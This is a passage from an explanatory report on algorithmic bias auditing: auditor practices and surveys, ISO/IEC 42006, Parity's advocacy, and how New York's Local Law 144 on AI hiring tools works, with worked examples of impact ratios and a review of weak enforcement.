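This approach depends heavily on the auditor's judgment, as O'Sullivan conceded when she told Aatresh and Hoffer that she recognized loaded questions on sight. A client can dismiss a finding based on that judgment as a matter of taste, and a lenient auditor can omit it without breaking any rule. She added that research had identified predictable ways that systems fail, and an auditor could put those on a checklist.

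Chowdhury told The Markup that without a checklist, plenty of people would call something an audit, "make a nice looking website and call it a day". O'Sullivan shared this worry, and told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that if a law required "audits", disingenuous businesses would rush in to supply them. O'Neil feared instead that laws would define an audit too narrowly.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits* proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which an accountant checks a company's accounts against published rules and gives an opinion on whether they comply. In a criterion audit, the auditor checks an AI system against published criteria. The system must meet every criterion, and the evidence must clearly show whether it does. The company submits documents, and the auditor verifies them, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation. The auditor then publishes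 the result for each criterion and an overall opinion.

The paper sets out 14 criteria for New York's hiring-tool law. Eight cover the calculation of impact ratios, three cover whether someone at the company is responsible for dealing with bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed the risks. The company also has to justify what it counts as a good outcome for a candidate, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose a tool ranks 100 men and 100 women and shows the recruiter 50 of them on the first page, 40 men and 10 women. If every ranked candidate counts as selected, both groups have a selection rate of 100% and the impact ratio is 1. If only the first page counts, the rates are 40% and 10%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.25. If recruiters rarely look past the first page, the lower figure better reflects the tool's effect on candidates.

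Fixed criteria let readers see what the auditor checked and compare one audit with another. An auditor can also cite them when a client objects. But an auditor who works only from a list can miss a harm that isn't on it. If the list didn't mention poverty, for example, COMPAS's questions about poverty would pass. Companies can also learn to produce documents that satisfy the criteria, and the paper acknowledges that checking a company's own tests protects less against rubber-stamping than running new ones.

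Under any standard, someone has to judge whether a risk assessment is good enough, and auditors mostly learn to do this on the job. The best arrangement is probably a fixed list of minimum checks plus interviews, with a duty to report serious problems the list doesn't cover.

### What auditors reported about their own work

Costanza-Chock and colleagues, including Joy Buolamwini and the auditing researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji, studied how auditors worked. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, interviewed ten leaders in the field, including O'Sullivan as head of Parity, and received 152 survey responses. Most respondents were in America or Europe. Only 56 had personally taken part in an audit, so the percentages for auditors are based on a small sample.

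Just 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. While 77% assessed accuracy and fairness, 51% checked whether people had a working way to report harm. In line with O'Sullivan's emphasis on interviews, 41% called it critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two respondents linked to documents showing that they had done so. Of 43 auditors asked for details of their process, seven provided documentation and four linked to results.

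Auditors' access to data and technical parts of the system depended on who employed them. Among second-party auditors, 58% lacked access they needed, while no first-party auditor reported this problem. Even a good audit might change little, since 80% of auditors had recommended changes that were never made.

Among respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits and 82% wanted it to require some disclosure of the results. They split almost evenly on whether regulation should define exactly what an audit entails. Formal accreditation of auditors was among the three least popular of 13 proposals, although the paper recommended considering it.

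Raji had already proposed something more ambitious in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. A national system for reporting harm would help determine what to audit, and a regulator would get certified auditors the data they need. The auditors would be third parties in the strict sense, so the company being audited could not use payment to influence them. But someone else would have to fund them, and a strict board might exclude journalists and campaigners, who have exposed some of the best-known failures.

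### The standards in late 2026

In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for one group of AI auditors, the firms that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). These systems are the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. Britain's national standards body, BSI (2025), presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors, a phrase Chowdhury had used four years earlier. Singapore has adopted it as a national standard. India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, has built it into the checklist it uses to assess them (*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, 2026).

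According to the checklist, the standard requires auditors to have at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI, and training and practice in auditing. This partly answers Chowdhury's complaint about unqualified sellers. A certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant risks, and cannot proceed if the client withholds information essential to the audit. It must also act if a client makes misleading claims about its certificate, such as implying that the certificate covers a product. A similar rule for bias audits would have required ORCAA to respond to HireVue's publicity.

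Certifiers may not consult for their clients on AI management or carry out the clients' internal audits, even under another name. They can point out where a client could improve but cannot recommend a specific solution. A company like Parity would therefore have had to choose, for each client, between certifying it and telling it what to do about bias, which O'Sullivan had called the "holy grail".

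The client still chooses and pays the certifier, even though ISO calls certification a "third-party" activity. The findings are confidential by default, and outsiders can learn little more than a certificate's status and scope. The standard also covers a company's procedures, so a job applicant cannot learn from a certificate whether a particular hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates.

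The organisations shaping these rules often have a commercial interest in them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital largely drive the field. It urges researchers to ask whose vision of auditing they are adopting. BSI convened British experts to help develop ISO/IEC 42006, and it sells copies of the standard and certifies companies' AI management systems.

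## What Parity asked of regulators, and how New York's audit law has worked

O'Sullivan did not expect many companies to audit their AI unless a law made them. In her second letter to NIST, she wrote that Parity had encountered the attitude "what we don't know can't hurt us" in several industries. Companies feared that an audit would find discrimination and lead to a fine. Where few rules applied, they feared that someone with a conscience would push for changes, which might derail the project.

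NIST was then drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. O'Sullivan predicted that the vast majority of companies would not adopt it without pressure from regulators. Her best evidence came from banking, where an international standard called BCBS 239 requires large investment banks to be able to reproduce important risk calculations. The banks were supposed to comply by 2016, but in 2021 she wrote that most still lagged behind. If banks struggle with rules they have to follow, other companies are unlikely to do similar work by choice, though the example also suggests that requiring the work doesn't ensure that companies do it.

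Parity stood to gain from compulsory audits, and O'Sullivan was relying on what she had heard from clients, not on a survey. But O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA competed with Parity, had described the same fear among companies' lawyers.

### Industry rules, outside experts and the banking model

In the first letter, O'Sullivan argued that a general framework for bias might be less useful than separate guides for particular industries. American law already gives borrowers the right to an explanation and to challenge incorrect information, while health companies have to follow rules on patient privacy. An auditor therefore has to check different things, using different data, in each industry. The drawback is that a vendor selling one model to both banks and hospitals would have to satisfy two sets of rules.

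She also wanted NIST to require companies to consult outside experts, including social scientists, advocacy groups and the people expected to use the system. The developers of a hiring model, for instance, would have to talk to people who have studied hiring where employers will use it. But NIST writes guidance and cannot compel companies to follow it. O'Sullivan did not say who would choose the experts or whether a company could overrule them, so a company might pick people who agreed with it.

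Her model for internal checks was SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance under which banks separate developers, risk managers and auditors. She described the three roles as adversarial. All three groups work for the bank, so this is still a first-party audit, but bank regulators enforce the guidance.

O'Sullivan admitted that the delays, which could last years, had held back banks' use of AI. She asked NIST to take this overhead into account and hoped its guidance would streamline the work. She did not say which checks a smaller company could safely drop.

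### What the Apple Card investigation left untested

The New York Department of Financial Services investigated Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, after some customers complained that women got lower credit limits than men. In March 2021 the department announced that it had found no violations of fair-lending law. O'Sullivan thought this gave other AI lenders "effective cover", because regulators put little pressure on lenders to measure some kinds of fairness.

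One of these is equalized odds. A lender meets this standard if it approves the same share of creditworthy people in every group, and also the same share of people who would default. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan:

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 48 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Applicants who would default | 2 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

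The lender approves half of each group, but it turns away 40% of the women who would repay and only 20% of the men who would. An investigator who compared only approval rates would miss this disparity.

O'Sullivan did not show that Apple Card would have failed such a test. The test is also hard to require because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid, a problem known as reject inference. Her broader complaint about old laws was less contentious. According to the title she cited, the regulator's own announcement called for updating the anti-discrimination laws that govern credit.

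### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, published draft rules in September 2022 and again that December. It adopted the final version in April 2023 and began enforcement in July. According to DCWP (2023), an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the employer has given notices to candidates or employees.

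The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the final rules, a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. One employer may therefore need an audit for a product that another can use without one. When DCWP first proposed the weighting test, the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could use two AI tools, give them equal weight, and have to audit neither.

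New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the text of the law, defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must test for disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex, but it can include other tests. DCWP's rules require little beyond selection rates and impact ratios for these groups and their combinations, such as Black women. Auditors do not have to check for bias by age or disability, or check whether the tool picks good employees.

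An early draft of the rules required only that the auditor not be involved in using or developing the tool. One commenter pointed out that this seemed to let a vendor's own staff audit its software if a different team had built it. The final rules exclude employees of the vendor or employer and anyone with a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, so an "independent" audit under this law is usually a second-party audit. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) reported that some employers had done early audits in-house, believing that another department counted as independent.

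Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites, including the number of applicants in each category. They must also tell candidates what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative. But they don't have to provide the alternative unless another law requires it, for example as an accommodation for a disability.

An employer whose audit shows a large disparity can keep using the tool. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require the employer to fix anything, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The city relied on publicity, hoping that job seekers would avoid employers with bad results and that employers would demand fairer software.

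### What S.T.O.P. and O'Sullivan said about the law

S.T.O.P., where O'Sullivan was then technology director, had warned about this weakness before the law passed. Its executive director, Albert Fox Cahn, told a city council committee that audits "aren't enough on their own" (Cahn 2020, *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*). Under the bill as it then stood, he said, a company could audit its product, find bias and go on selling it. Cahn testified in his own name and did not mention O'Sullivan, so the testimony is evidence of her organisation's position but not necessarily of hers.

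Cahn wanted the city to ban any tool with reported evidence of bias in the past year, and to let workers sue both the vendor and the employer. He attached a letter in which 12 organisations, including S.T.O.P., the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the New York Civil Liberties Union, said they could not support the bill as drafted. The final law requires an independent auditor and publication, as the critics had wanted, but it contains neither the ban nor the right to sue.

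O'Sullivan was more favourable two years later, when she commented on the first draft rules as head of Parity. On the web page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), she called the law a "landmark" and its guidance "desperately needed", but warned that it might not reduce discrimination. If the city asked for only a few ratios, clients would have less reason to buy a thorough audit. This was a commercial worry for Parity as well as a public one.

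She was also concerned about what the ratios would leave out. For example, a hiring manager who makes a special effort to hire women could offset the effect of a tool that ranks them too low, and an audit of who got hired would then not reveal the problem. She recommended examining the tool's training data, methods and use alongside the numbers, which DCWP did not require.

The final rules settled some of her practical questions. Auditors may not infer race or sex from other data. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may use test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Interviewees for *Auditing Work* said some auditors still guessed applicants' race or gender from their names, despite the ban. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half male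 and half female.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

O'Sullivan had also asked whether a vendor could do one broad analysis for all its customers. The rules largely allow this. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool if the employer has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

Suppose two employers use the same software and pool their data:

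| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer B | 25 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.56 (men) |
| Pooled | 75 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.93 (women) |

Employer A selects women at half the rate of men, and Employer B selects men at just over half the rate of women. In the pooled data, 37.5% of men and 35% of women are selected, so women's impact ratio is 0.93, and both employers can post that figure. A woman applying to Employer A would see a result well above 0.8 and have no way of knowing that she was half as likely as a man to be selected.

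This is what O'Sullivan meant when she told Computer Weekly that averages can cover up harm. In her comment to DCWP, she gave the similar example of a tool that is fair in nursing but discriminates in engineering. Pooling data across jobs can hide that disparity even within a single company. The 12 organisations made much the same point in 2020, when they wrote that disparate impact depends on the applicants for a particular job and that a proper audit therefore needs data from the employer.

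Pooling records from several employers can help when a small employer has too few applicants for a meaningful test, and it can reveal a fault in the software itself. Publishing both the pooled figure and the employer's own would be better, with a warning where the employer has few applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues found what they called "silent duplicates" among the published audits. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results. Pooled data might explain the overlap, but readers couldn't tell whether it did. Often they also couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

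### What the impact ratio measures

Many tools give candidates a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the rules define the "scoring rate" as the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate. The audit would not show this, because it uses the median instead of the employer's cut-off.

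Readers of an audit are likely to compare its ratios with the four-fifths threshold, though the law does not require employers to meet it. Fred Oswald of Rice University explained in the 2022 comments why the threshold can mislead. If a tool selects 1.5% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 0.75 and fails, though the gap is only half a percentage point. Rates of 76% and 95% give a ratio of 0.80 and pass, though the gap is 19 points and the tool rejects one group almost five times as often as the other.

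The four-fifths threshold is also not the legal test for discrimination. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), the latter two then at Parity, criticised computer scientists for treating it as if it were. American courts generally give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and have to decide whom to compare. To judge whether a Brooklyn fire service hires too few women, for example, a court might compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and the answers could differ. Even after a plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer can argue that the practice is necessary for the business. A ratio of 0.7 or 0.9 therefore does not establish on its own whether an employer has discriminated illegally.

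### What the published audits found

Two studies of the published audits counted low impact ratios in different ways, which explains much of the difference between their results. *Null Compliance* (2024) counted individual ratios in 13 different audit reports from late 2023 and found that only nine of 386 were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected 116 audits up to November 2024, counted the audits with at least one ratio below 0.8 and found that 53% had one. An audit may report a dozen or more ratios, for women, Asian men, Black women and so on, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The later study also had a larger sample.

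The 53% figure also suggests that employers and vendors were not hiding every bad result. But some low ratios may come from very small groups, and missing data may conceal others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question, an assumption they acknowledged was extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios fell below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

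Auditors were uneasy about the data. *Auditing Work* quotes one as saying that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Interviewees also had trouble getting data from vendors, who often held it but had no duties under the law. The 16 interviewees were experts and practitioners who worked with the law and knew better than most people how the audits were done. Several also sold audits or related services, so they had an interest in better access and clearer standards.

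### Why so few employers published an audit

All of these are faults in the audits that exist. Most employers have not published one at all.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of workers such as cleaners or shop staff. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

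These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use AI in hiring, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might be ignoring its obligations. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Another had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

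The definition was deliberately narrow. In *Auditing Work*, interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. Civil society groups had asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt.

Liability probably explains some of the missing audits too. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.5 would help the plaintiffs' lawyers. O'Sullivan had described a similar problem to NIST, but these companies had the audit done and withheld the result.

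The federal part of this threat weakened in April 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Applicants can still sue, so employers still have a reason to keep bad results private. One remedy would be a safe harbour that protects employers from some liability for results they publish under the law, but it could also take away evidence from people who had suffered discrimination.

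### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

Employers faced little risk of enforcement. The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP depended on complaints, but applicants often don't know that software has scored them. Complaining was also difficult. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

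DCWP had found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, where Jiahao Chen was working by April 2025.

DLA Piper reported in January 2026 that DCWP had agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCWP promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. These steps could help it catch employers who wrongly claim an exemption. But better enforcement would not change what an audit has to measure, and Employer A could still comply by publishing a ratio of 0.93.
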